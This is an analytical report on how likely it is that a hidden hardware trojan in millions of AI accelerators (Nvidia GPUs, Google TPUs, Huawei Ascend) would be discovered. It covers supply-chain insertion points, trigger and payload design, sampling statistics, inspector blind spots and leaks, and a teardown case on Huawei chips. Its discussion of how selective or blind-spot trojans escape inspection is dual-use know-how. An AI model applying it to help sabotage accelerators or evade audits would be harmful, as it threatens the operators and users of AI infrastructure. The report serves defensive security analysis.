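# The chance that a silicon trojan in millions of AI accelerators is discovered

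## What a silicon trojan is and who could find one

A silicon trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits that adds a harmful function. Researchers usually call it a hardware trojan. An update can replace malicious software but cannot remove transistors from a chip, so the owner of an altered chip can only work around the harmful function or stop using the chip.

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Companies train and run their AI models on them, so a trojan in an accelerator would be valuable to a state that wanted to steal a model or spoil its results. The trojan would also be unusually exposed if every unit carried it, because customers would own, send back for repair, resell and take apart millions of chips containing the evidence. Whether anybody would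 notice depends on who looks, what equipment they use, and what they have to compare the chip with.

### From specification to data center

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, describes the stages of a chip's life. A chip begins as a written specification. Engineers turn the specification into code in a hardware description language, which reads much like a program and describes how data moves between the chip's registers. They seldom write all the code themselves, because they can buy ready-made blocks from other companies and connect them to their own work. Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. More software positions every gate and routes the wires. This produces the design file, a geometric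 layout usually in a format called GDSII. A foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, can make the chip from this file.

Some companies do all this in-house, while others, such as Google with its TPU, pass the later stages to an external design house. According to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's documentation for its counts of AI chips, Google designs the TPU's high-level architecture. Broadcom handles the physical design, including the final layout, and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry.

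The foundry builds the circuits on silicon wafers, which are cut into pieces called dies. Packaging joins one or more dies to stacks of fast memory. Each GPU in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, holds two dies. Server makers mount the packages on boards and in racks, and an operator installs the racks in a data center.

Someone could make a hidden change to a chip's circuits at almost any point up to the end of fabrication. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith et al.) lists four possible attackers, who are the designer, the vendor of a circuit block bought for the design, someone who intercepts the design files between companies, and the manufacturer. Often only one of them needs to be malicious. After fabrication the circuits on the die are fixed, so an assembler or server maker who wanted to tamper would have to swap a die or add a part, which is a different kind of attack and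 leaves different traces.

### Trigger, payload and reach

Most trojans in the research literature have a trigger, which is the condition that switches the trojan on, and a payload, which is what the trojan then does. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on accelerators, describes payloads that leak information, corrupt the chip's output or make the chip unavailable to its users.

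A trigger makes a trojan hard to find by testing or using the chip. Manufacturers test finished chips by feeding them inputs and checking the outputs. These tests cover a tiny part of the conditions a chip could meet in use, and engineers choose them to catch manufacturing defects, not sabotage. Lee and colleagues point out that a trojan that acts only rarely can pass them. An accelerator could also run for years without meeting the trigger condition, giving correct answers throughout. A trojan with no trigger would act constantly, so testers and users would be far more likely to catch it.

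An inspector can instead look for the extra circuitry, which is on the die even if the attacker never triggers the trojan.

A trojan can be fleet-wide, meaning it is present in every unit of a chip model, or selective, meaning it is present in only a fraction of them. Foundries print circuits through masks, which work roughly like stencils, so a change in the design file or the masks ends up in every die made from them. Altering only some units takes a separate production step, which involves more people and creates more records.

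For the inspector the two cases are nearly opposites. Any unit of a fleet-wide trojan will serve as a specimen, including one bought second-hand. With a selective trojan, an inspector may open a clean chip, report truthfully that it is clean, and leave everybody misinformed about the rest. But a selective trojan also creates a discrepancy that a fleet-wide one does not, since two chips that ought to be identical no longer are. (Being present is also not the same as being active. An attacker could put a trojan in every unit and use it on a handful of targets.)

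### How many accelerators there are

Makers rarely publish unit counts, so the figures below are mostly sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which it derives from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. The Amazon figure is the company's own.

| Maker | Accelerators delivered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 9.5 million | 2022 to October 2025 |
| Google (TPU) | about 5.7 million | late 2022 to early November 2025 |
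| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | about 1.4 million | to early February 2026 |
| Huawei (Ascend) | about 1.25 million | 2024 and 2025 |
| AMD (Instinct) | about 0.8 million | 2024 to September 2025 |

That makes close to 19 million chips. Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips would add somewhere between 200,000 and a million for 2024.

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that mostly span a factor of about two. It counts chips delivered, some of which may not have been installed yet, and does not subtract retired ones. The Nvidia estimate is the best supported, because the company has disclosed its own totals of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 the group cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5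 million to about 1.4 million, after Amazon published a figure. Two analysts put Huawei's 2025 production at 700,000 to 800,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain.

The fleet of December 2026 is certainly larger. NVIDIA reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Neither rate can be applied directly to the number of chips, because newer models are more powerful and more expensive.

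The relevant number for a fleet-wide trojan is the count for one chip model, not the 19 million. Nvidia's H100 and H200, which differ mainly in their memory, are the largest group in Epoch AI's data, at about 4.3 million together. Google has about 2.4 million TPU v5e chips and 2.3 million v6e chips. Each Blackwell package has two large dies, so 3 million GPUs contain 6 million of them.

A few companies buy a large share of AI accelerators, so there are far fewer owners who might notice a trojan than there are chips. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle together accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025. A single operations team may look after hundreds of thousands of accelerators. That gives the team a great deal of data, but it applies one set of tools and one policy on what to investigate to all of them.

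Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia data-center chip typically lasts 3 to 6 years, though the exact figure is disputed. On that estimate, a GPU delivered in late 2025 would work until some time between late 2028 and late 2031. A trojan is of no use to the attacker once the accelerator is scrapped, but a laboratory can still open the chip for inspection as easily as a new one.

### Who could look

Six groups have some chance of finding a trojan in an accelerator. Teardown firms take products apart to identify and analyze the components, often for paying clients. Academic reverse engineers study how to recover a circuit from the physical chip. Governments run programs to check the chips that go into weapons and other sensitive systems. The maker's failure analysts look for the physical cause when a customer returns a faulty unit. Fleet operators watch their machines for errors and odd behavior.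 Rival states have reason to suspect foreign chips and have laboratories to examine them.

The table sets out what each would typically have. The last column is a judgment from incentives, and individual firms and agencies will differ.

| Inspector | Chips | Design file | Operating data | Looks for | Would it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teardown firm | A few, bought on the market | No | No | Who made the parts, how, and at what cost | To clients first; a striking find would be good publicity |
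| Academic reverse engineers | A few, often older models | Only if a maker shares it | No | Differences from a reference; proof that a method works | Yes, probably after warning the maker |
| Government program | Samples from suppliers | Sometimes, by contract | From its own systems | Tampering and counterfeits | Seldom; the finding may be classified |
| Maker's failure analysts | Returned and unsold units | Yes | Test records and customers' fault reports | The cause of one particular fault | Reluctantly; affected customers might hear privately |
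| Fleet operator | Up to millions | No, unless it designs its own chips | Yes, in bulk | Wrong results, crashes, unexpected traffic | Perhaps; operators do publish on faults |
| Rival state | Bought or smuggled units | Only if stolen | From chips in its own country | Hidden access, and designs worth copying | If exposure hurts an opponent more than silence would |

Few of these inspectors are looking specifically for trojans. Teardown clients mostly want to know about costs and suppliers, and failure analysts stop once they have explained the fault. Only the government and rival-state inspectors make sabotage a high priority, and they are the least likely to tell the public. But even a secret discovery could hurt the attacker, because a government that quietly removed the affected chips from its own systems would make the trojan useless there.

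One organization seldom has every kind of access. Nvidia has the design files of its GPUs, but its customers have most of the chips and the data on how they behave in use. Google comes closest to having everything, because it designs the architecture of its TPUs and also operates a large fleet of them. It had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of TPUs, according to Epoch AI.

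### The golden reference

To find a trojan, an engineer who has opened an accelerator and imaged all of its circuits needs to compare the images with a design file or a chip that she knows is clean. Such a file or chip is usually called a golden reference.

An engineer at the maker has the design file, which records where every transistor and wire should be, so she can look for differences. Software can lay images of the chip over the layout and mark any mismatches, and she does not have to understand a marked circuit to know it should not be there.

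An outsider without the file has a much harder job. She must recover the gates and wires from the images, reconstruct the netlist, work out what each part does on a chip with billions of transistors, and then decide which parts do not belong. Real chips are full of innocent circuitry that no public manual explains. Sisejkovic and colleagues mention one common sort, the extra wiring and registers that design houses add so that testers can read a chip's internal state. The maker can look up what such a test circuit is for, but to an outsider it may look rather similar to an attacker's way in.

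A second chip can sometimes substitute for the missing file. Comparing two chips will expose a selective trojan if only one of them has it, but it won't expose a fleet-wide trojan, because both chips carry the same change.

The maker's advantage also depends on where the trojan entered. If an insider at the design company put it in, or it arrived inside a bought-in block, then it is already in the design file. The foundry manufactures that file faithfully, so the images match the layout everywhere and the comparison finds nothing. Warnecke and colleagues point out that when the designer or a supplier is the culprit, no clean version exists to compare against. In their view, the remaining option is to reverse-engineer the circuit and look for malicious functions, which puts the maker in roughly the same position as the outsider.

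A perfect match between the chip and its layout clears only the foundry. The TPU again serves as an example of who holds what. If Google compared a finished chip with the layout that Broadcom prepared, it would be checking TSMC's work. To check the layout, Google would have to show that it computes the same function as the description Google originally handed over, which is called equivalence checking. Each stage back clears one more party, until the engineers reach code that has no earlier version, which somebody has to read and understand.

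### The public record

No trojan inserted at a foundry appears to have been publicly confirmed in a commercial chip. The firmest statement on this dates from January 2023, when Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote that hardware trojans "have not been reported in the wild". For the period from then to December 2026, the conclusion that none has been confirmed is provisional.

Warnecke and colleagues have demonstrated a backdoor within a commercial accelerator design, so the idea is not far-fetched. The lack of recorded cases could mean that nobody has tried this at a foundry, that somebody did and the inspectors missed it, or that an inspector found it and kept quiet. How strongly this lack of cases supports the first explanation depends on how many chips people have examined with methods that can detect such a change. For most commercial chips, the inspectors with the best access were examining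 them for other reasons.

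## How the chance of discovery grows with chips, inspectors and years

Stripping a die layer by layer to photograph its circuits destroys the chip, so an inspector opens only a sample and draws conclusions about the rest. If she picks the chips at random and never misses a trojan in a chip she opens, statisticians can calculate exactly how much the sample will reveal. Neither condition holds in practice, but the ideal case is the easiest place to begin.

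### Sampling a batch

Suppose a batch has N chips, a of them contain the trojan, and the inspector destroys t. There are C(N, t) ways to choose t chips from N, all equally likely, and C(N−a, t) of those samples consist only of clean chips. Her chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − C(N−a, t) / C(N, t)

If two of ten chips are altered and an inspector picks three at random to destroy and examine, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain no altered chip. She therefore has a 53% chance of finding the trojan.

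Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, used this set-up to explain why destructive inspection works poorly against selective trojans. They gave three examples of how much of a batch an inspector must destroy for a 99% chance of detection:

- 8%, for a batch of 100,000 with 50 altered chips
- 58%, for a batch of 10,000 with five altered chips
- 99%, for a batch of 10,000 with one altered chip

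The first two figures are slightly too low for 99% confidence. If the inspector destroys 8% of the larger batch, each altered chip escapes with a probability of 0.92, and all 50 escape with a probability of about 0.92^50, or 1.5%. That gives 98.5% confidence, and 99% requires destroying about 8.8% of the batch. In the second example, destroying 58% gives 98.7% confidence, and 99% requires about 60%. The third figure is right. These corrections don't change the argument that finding a few altered chips in a batch by destroying chips is very expensive.

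The percentages give a misleading impression of the effect of batch size. In both of the first two examples, 0.05% of the chips are altered. The inspector destroys about 8,800 chips from the larger batch and 6,000 from the smaller one. With the same 0.05% altered, she would never need to destroy more than about 9,200 chips, however large the fleet.

### The altered fraction

When the sample is a tiny part of the fleet, taking out one chip barely changes the odds for the next. The formula then simplifies to

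1 − (1 − f)^t

where f is the altered fraction, a/N. The size of the fleet has dropped out. If 1% of the chips are altered, 95% confidence takes 258 chips from a batch of 1,000, 294 from a batch of 10,000, and 299 from the 4.3 million H100s and H200s in Epoch AI's data. If 0.1% are altered, it takes 2,995. (A good approximation for 95% confidence is three divided by the fraction.) If the trojan is fleet-wide, one chip is enough.

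A large fleet does help an attacker who needs only a fixed number of altered chips, because the fraction of chips that are altered shrinks as the fleet grows. If 1,000 of 4.3 million chips were altered, an inspector would have to destroy about 12,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is far more than a teardown firm would buy.

*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes when a foundry might alter only some of the chips. The foundry would need a separate mask for those chips, and would pay for one if the trojan were valuable enough. The paper's example is a batch of smart cards for logging in to a bank, where compromising even a small share of the cards could bring in a lot of money.

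A separate mask has a side effect on sampling, because the altered chips would come off the same wafers and might well be shipped together. An inspector who buys a box of 30 chips from one production lot may be getting 30 copies of the same answer. Vets who test cattle have the same difficulty with cows from one herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

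D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of animals sampled from each herd, and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are, from 0 (no more alike than animals from different herds) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by D gives roughly the equivalent number of independent observations.

If an inspector buys 300 chips as ten lots of 30, and the correlation between chips in the same lot (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect (D) is 6.8. The 300 chips then provide about as much information as 44 chips chosen independently. If every lot is either wholly altered or wholly clean, ρ is 1 and the 300 chips provide only as much information as ten. The chance of catching a trojan present in 1% of lots is then about 10%, compared with 95% for 300 independently chosen chips. An inspector looking for a selective trojan should therefore buy single chips from many sellers and production dates.

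### Inspections that miss things

Sensitivity is the chance that an inspection of a chip containing a trojan notices it. With a sensitivity of s, each randomly chosen chip exposes the trojan with a probability of f·s, and the chance of at least one detection becomes

1 − (1 − f·s)^t

Epidemiologists use the same formula to judge whether a region is free of a cattle disease, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in a review of such methods. The table gives the number of chips needed for 95% confidence in a large fleet.

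| Altered fraction | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (fleet-wide) | 1 | 5 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The chance that inspecting a randomly chosen chip reveals the trojan is the fraction of chips that carry it multiplied by the inspection's sensitivity, which is the chance of detecting the trojan in a chip that has it. If every chip carries the trojan and the inspection detects it one time in ten, the chance is the same as for a perfect inspection when one chip in ten carries it. In either case, a laboratory would probably find the trojan after inspecting a few dozen chips.

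That conclusion is too optimistic because it assumes that every miss is independent of the others. Some misses are independent, such as those caused by flaws in preparing a specimen. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describe how dust can hide features of a circuit and how uneven etching can wear part of a layer away. A second specimen may well be readable where the first was spoiled. But if the microscope cannot show the difference between the altered circuit and the intended one, inspectors will miss it in the twenty-ninth chip just as they did in the first. This kind of miss is the main concern for a fleet-wide trojan, which is the same in every unit.

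Meletis and colleagues note that disease surveillance programs usually assume there are no false alarms, because vets follow up every positive result until they confirm or dismiss it. A chip's maker can likewise check a suspected trojan against the design records, but an outsider without those records could photograph a trojan, suspect it, and still lack the evidence to publish responsibly.

### Several inspectors and a shared blind spot

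Now suppose several inspectors examine the same chip model, and inspector i has a chance q_i of finding a fleet-wide trojan in a given year. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of their chances of failing:

1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_n)

If ten independent inspectors each have a 10% chance of finding the trojan in a year, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, in one year and 88% in two. For a given average, this combined chance is lowest when the inspectors are equally likely to succeed. One good laboratory with a 55% chance and nine weak ones with 5% each also average 10%, but together they have a 72% chance in one year.

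The weak point is the assumption that inspectors detect trojans independently. They may share a blind spot, a kind of change that none of their methods can detect, however many inspectors there are. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such blind spots exist. In each of the four chips studied, some circuit elements with different functions looked the same in one type of electron-microscope image.

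Let b be the probability that the trojan lies in the blind spot, and let the 10% apply only to trojans outside it. With b at 30%, the chance that at least one of the ten inspectors finds the trojan within a year falls from 65% to 0.7 × 65%, or 46%. Doubling the number of inspectors raises it to 61%. Adding more inspectors or more years can never raise it above 70%.

Once there are a few competent inspectors, another with the same equipment adds little, but one with a different method could add much more. If the existing inspectors cannot see 30% of possible changes and the new method reveals half of those, the ceiling on the chance of discovery rises from 70% to 85%, even if the new inspector works slowly. The 30% is only an illustration. The real figure is hard to estimate for any chip, because nobody can count the changes that every method misses.

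### From yearly chances to a discovery rate

An attacker cares about how long the trojan stays secret, so it is more convenient to work in continuous time. The discovery rate, h, is the expected number of discoveries per year while a trojan remains hidden. For a trojan outside the blind spot and a constant rate, the chance of surviving T years is exp(−hT). (The ten inspectors above correspond to a rate of about 1.05 a year, since exp(−1.05) is 35%.) A trojan inside the blind spot survives any number of inspections. Putting the two together gives

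S(T) = b + (1 − b)·exp(−hT)

The rate, h, is the sum of every inspector's contribution, which is her number of inspections per year multiplied by their sensitivity to trojans outside the blind spot and by the chance that she discloses what she finds. If laboratories carried out 20 suitable inspections of a chip model a year, with 5% sensitivity and a 50% chance of disclosure, h would be 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year. For a selective trojan, the product also includes the altered fraction.

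The table shows the chance that a trojan is still secret when b is 30%.

| Discovery rate | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 93% | 82% | 72% | 56% |
| 0.5 a year | 72% | 46% | 36% | 30% |
| 1.0 a year | 56% | 33% | 30% | 30% |

When h is low, the chance of discovery depends mostly on h, so extra inspections are worthwhile, but when h is high, it depends almost entirely on b. With h at 0.5, the chance that the trojan stays secret for five years is 36%, and it would be 8% if there were no blind spot.

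Of the three quantities, the chance of disclosure is probably the hardest for an outsider to estimate. The closest public figures concern security flaws in general. The US government uses a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw it knows about or keep it secret. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of those were reconsidered cases from earlier years, so disclosure can come long after discovery. The share disclosed is unknown because, as Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out, the number of flaws submitted for review appears only in a classified report, and the government can withhold some flaws from review altogether.

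Disclosure also fits the multiplication less well than the other two quantities. An agency that finds a trojan and keeps it secret will presumably do the same if it finds that trojan again, so its later inspections don't make public discovery more likely. An attacker also has reason to care about private discoveries. In the example, leaving out the 50% chance of disclosure gives one discovery a year, public or private.

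#### Estimating the blind spot from data

Medical statisticians call the survival formula a mixture cure model. Some patients are cured and never relapse, while the others relapse at some rate, so the curve of patients who remain well flattens out above zero. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can estimate the cured share, which corresponds to b, only if they follow patients for longer than the uncured ones take to relapse. Before then, the data look the same whether a patient who is still well is cured or about to relapse. In the tutorial's example, a leukemia trial, the curve has a clear plateau after seven years of follow-up but none when the same data are cut off at one year.

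The same ambiguity affects trojans. Suppose one type has no blind spot and a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, and another has a 50% blind spot and a rate of 0.24. After one year, 90% of the first type and 89% of the second would still be secret. After three years, 74% of each would be, and after ten years, 37% of the first and 55% of the second. A decade of records on many trojans could be used to distinguish the two types, but no such records exist for trojans inserted at foundries. The value of b therefore has to be estimated from knowledge of the inspection methods or from tests on chips with known changes.

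#### Leaks

The rate so far leaves out the people who know about the trojan because they helped create it. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* contains a model of how conspiracies are exposed. Each participant has a tiny chance p of revealing the plot in each unit of time, by accident or on purpose. With N(t) participants at time t, the rate of exposure is 1 − (1 − p)^N(t). If 20 people knew about a trojan and each had a 0.1% chance a year of revealing it, the chance of exposure would be about 2% a year, or 18% over ten years.

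The leak rate, g, is small beside the inspection rates in the table, but a leak can expose a trojan that no microscope can see. Leaks multiply the whole survival formula by exp(−gT), so the chance of survival no longer levels off at b. With b at 30% and an inspection rate of 0.5 a year, a leak rate of 2% a year lowers the chance that the trojan stays secret for ten years from 30% to 25%.

The conspiracy model also allows the rate to change over time. The simple formula assumes a constant rate, but replacing hT with the sum of the yearly rates removes that assumption. A chip's rate could fall as it ages, because teardown firms are most interested in new models, or rise, because inspection methods improve and a laboratory could re-examine an old chip with a better microscope. Better methods might also shrink the blind spot, so b is constant only while the methods stay the same.

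### What a larger fleet changes

A trojan in four million chips is easier to find than a trojan in ten thousand chips, even though fleet size dropped out of the sampling formula. There are two reasons for this, and neither involves sampling.

A larger fleet runs for more chip-hours, so a trojan has more chances to misbehave where somebody might notice. Suppose ordinary work sets off the trojan by accident once in ten billion chip-hours. A fleet of 10,000 chips running all year would accumulate 88 million chip-hours and average less than one incident a century. The 4.3 million H100s and H200s would accumulate about 38 billion chip-hours and average almost four incidents a year. This part of the discovery rate grows in proportion to the number of altered chips in use.

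Most of those incidents would not lead to discovery. An operator would have to notice the error, take it more seriously than the ordinary faults around it, and trace it to the circuits. If one incident in a thousand were traced to the circuits, four incidents a year would add 0.004 a year to the discovery rate. Many of the hours also test the same things, since thousands of accelerators training one model perform very similar calculations. If ordinary work can never meet the trigger condition, extra hours add nothing to the discovery rate until the attacker uses the trojan.

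More chips can also mean more owners, each with a reason to inspect and a chip to open. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance a year of commissioning an inspection that finds the trojan. If five companies own the whole fleet, the chance that at least one finds it is 5% a year. If 500 independent companies own the same chips, the chance is 99% a year.

AI accelerators are closer to the first case. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, even as the fleet grew quickly. Google is the extreme example, with about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Around three quarters of Google's share comes from its own TPUs, which add many operating hours to the fleet but only one owner.

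The number of owners matters less if outsiders can buy the chip second-hand, because they can inspect it without the previous owner's permission. If a chip is rarely resold, discovery depends more on whether its owners are curious enough to inspect it.

### How independent the inspectors are

The formula for several inspectors assumes that their misses are independent. Software engineers have tested a similar assumption about programmers. If separate teams write versions of the same program and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among the versions should remove nearly all errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities, who did not communicate, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict.

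*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

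According to a theory that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, and that Littlewood and Miller extended in 1989, such results occur because some inputs are hard for every version, so even independently written versions fail together. Similarly, if some trojans are hard for every inspector to find, the chance of discovery falls even when none is impossible to find. Suppose each of the ten inspectors has a 19% chance a year of finding an easy kind of change and a 1% chance of finding a hard one, and that the two kinds are equally likely. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one inspector finds the trojan in a year is 49%, rather than the 65% it would be if all changes were equally hard to find. After five years the inspectors would have found nearly all the easy changes but would still be missing about 60% of the hard ones.

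A shared reference can hurt the chance of discovery more than a shared difficulty. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate checks on a satellite catalog that imported the same set of constants. The checks would always agree on the quantities those constants defined, even when the answer was wrong. Somebody found the errors only by going back to the catalog's own documentation. Similarly, if chip inspectors all compared their images with a design file that already contained the trojan, ten matches would be no better evidence of a clean chip than one.

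Published work on hardware reverse engineering suggests that inspectors use similar methods and study similar chips. Karadağ and colleagues describe one general sequence of steps for recovering a circuit from a chip, from stripping the layers to tracing the wires in the images. The equipment can cost millions of dollars, so mainly government agencies, defense contractors and specialized companies can use it in practice. Most of the papers that name a manufacturing process deal with older ones, introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover FinFETs, the type of transistor used in accelerators such as the H100, and none covers the type that is now replacing it.

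The survey leaves out papers whose main subject is trojans, and governments and companies may have abilities they do not publish. Even so, ten academic laboratories clearly count as fewer than ten independent inspectors of a modern accelerator. If the laboratories fell into three groups, and the members of each group always succeeded or failed together, their chance of finding a trojan in a year would be 27% instead of 65%.

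Redundancy can still help when failures aren't independent. In the experiment with coding agents, a single program failed on 387 of the million cases on average, while a majority vote among three programs failed on 131. Inspectors don't need a majority, since one inspector with good evidence can expose a trojan that all the others missed. The best additions to a group of microscopists are therefore people who would miss trojans for different reasons, such as a fleet operator who studies wrong results. A change that looks normal in an image can still produce an incorrect sum.

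## Commercial teardown: the TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend accelerators

In 2024 the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator card, ground down the processor and found a die that TSMC had manufactured. US export rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020, so the find suggested that somebody had got around them. TechInsights had exposed something in an AI accelerator that a company had strong reasons to hide. But it could still have missed a trojan in the same die, because an analyst can recognize a foundry's work from almost any part of a chip without examining the rest.

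### From the first orders to the 910C

TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910, which was in production in 2019. Huawei never officially launched the successor, the Ascend 910B, but the chip appeared in servers as early as 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*. heise online's *Surprise* explains that observers assumed SMIC, China's largest foundry, was making it.

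TSMC was making dies for the 910B. The orders seem to have come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining equipment. Two people told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in the 910B, according to Daily Sabah's *TSMC halted shipments to China firm over Huawei chip link* (2024). Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei.

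TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. But heise online doubted that TSMC could have failed to recognize the chip unless Huawei had greatly changed the design since the first 910. Die photographs by the enthusiast Kurnalsalts show large differences, including fewer cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

TechInsights had bought an Atlas 300T A2 card, which carries the 910B, and by October 2024 TSMC knew of the firm's finding. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) cites a Taiwanese official, who told AFP that TSMC established on October 11 that chips it made for a customer had ended up with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. The public heard about the die on October 22, when Bloomberg quoted people familiar with TechInsights'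 unpublished report. Reuters named Sophgo four days later. Verdict reported that a US order covering AI chips with 7-nanometer or more advanced designs took effect on November 11.

TechInsights then opened the next model, the Ascend 910C, and announced on August 25, 2025 that it had completed its initial analyses (TechInsights, 2025). On October 3, news broke that several samples contained TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Law, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a more recent one.

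Reports disagreed about which die TSMC had made. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argued that SMIC made the dies for the newer 910B and 910C, and that Huawei's intermediaries had obtained only the original 910 die. The 2025 teardown contradicts this for the 910C. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired contained TSMC dies.

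### How many dies, and for how long

There are two main estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million (*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number above 2.9 million. CSIS calculates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, so even with no defects TSMC would have processed 25,000 wafers on the lower estimate and 36,000 on the higher.

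Both figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other. Huawei's sales provide a rough check on them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910C holds two dies, so the two years' shipments needed about 2 million dies. CSIS's sources said that a quarter of 910Cs failed during packaging, which would raise the number of dies needed to about 2.4 million. Some of the dies came from SMIC, but Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei still had TSMC dies in stock. These numbers easily fit the higher estimate, but the check is weak because most of them come from the same team.

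The date of the first shipment isn't public. Tom's Hardware places TSMC's production for the intermediaries in 2023 and 2024, so 9 to 21 months passed before TSMC stopped it. If the 910Bs seen in 2022 already contained such dies, the delay was up to 33 months. Most of the delay probably had little to do with the difficulty of the analysis. Huawei had published no official documentation for the card or the chip, and a teardown firm first had to get a card and decide it was worth opening.

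If nearly all the cards contained TSMC dies, as the later samples suggest, examining one card was enough to find a TSMC die. The case resembles a fleet-wide trojan in this respect.

### What analysts do at each level

A teardown can stop at any of several levels, each slower and more expensive than the last. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) describe most of these levels in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a study of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. The study was the first public report from a laboratory that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, opened in Oregon.

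At the package level, analysts take the product apart, list the components and read their markings. In some of the phones, Ahmad and Wagner found memory from the Chinese maker CXMT whose marking dated its packaging to week 45 of 2025. They used X-ray scans to measure the memory dies inside. At this level, analysts would probably notice if an attacker had added a whole extra chip.

Next, analysts remove the packaging and photograph the die. Processor cores, memory and other large blocks are visible as distinct areas, and a map of them is called a floorplan. Ahmad and Wagner compared floorplans and found that the Kirin 9030 had larger caches and one more mid-sized core than its predecessor. According to its July 2024 list of reports, TechInsights sells a floorplan analysis of the original Ascend 910 that also covers the manufacturing process, wiring layers, memory cell types and manufacturing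 cost.

Analysts measure individual transistors by cutting thin slices through the die and viewing them from the side in an electron microscope. The fins, which are upright strips of silicon in modern transistors, were 30 to 32 nanometers apart in SMIC's Kirin 9030 and 34 nanometers apart in a chip from TSMC's comparable N6 process. The standard cells, the small building blocks of the logic, were 228 nanometers high in the SMIC chip and 240 in the TSMC one. Analysts can use measurements like these to tell one foundry's chips from another's.

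The deepest level of teardown is full circuit extraction, which reconstructs the netlist from images of every layer. A firm might do this for one small block in a patent dispute. Extracting a whole accelerator would be an enormous amount of work, and no teardown firm appears to have announced doing so for a current model.

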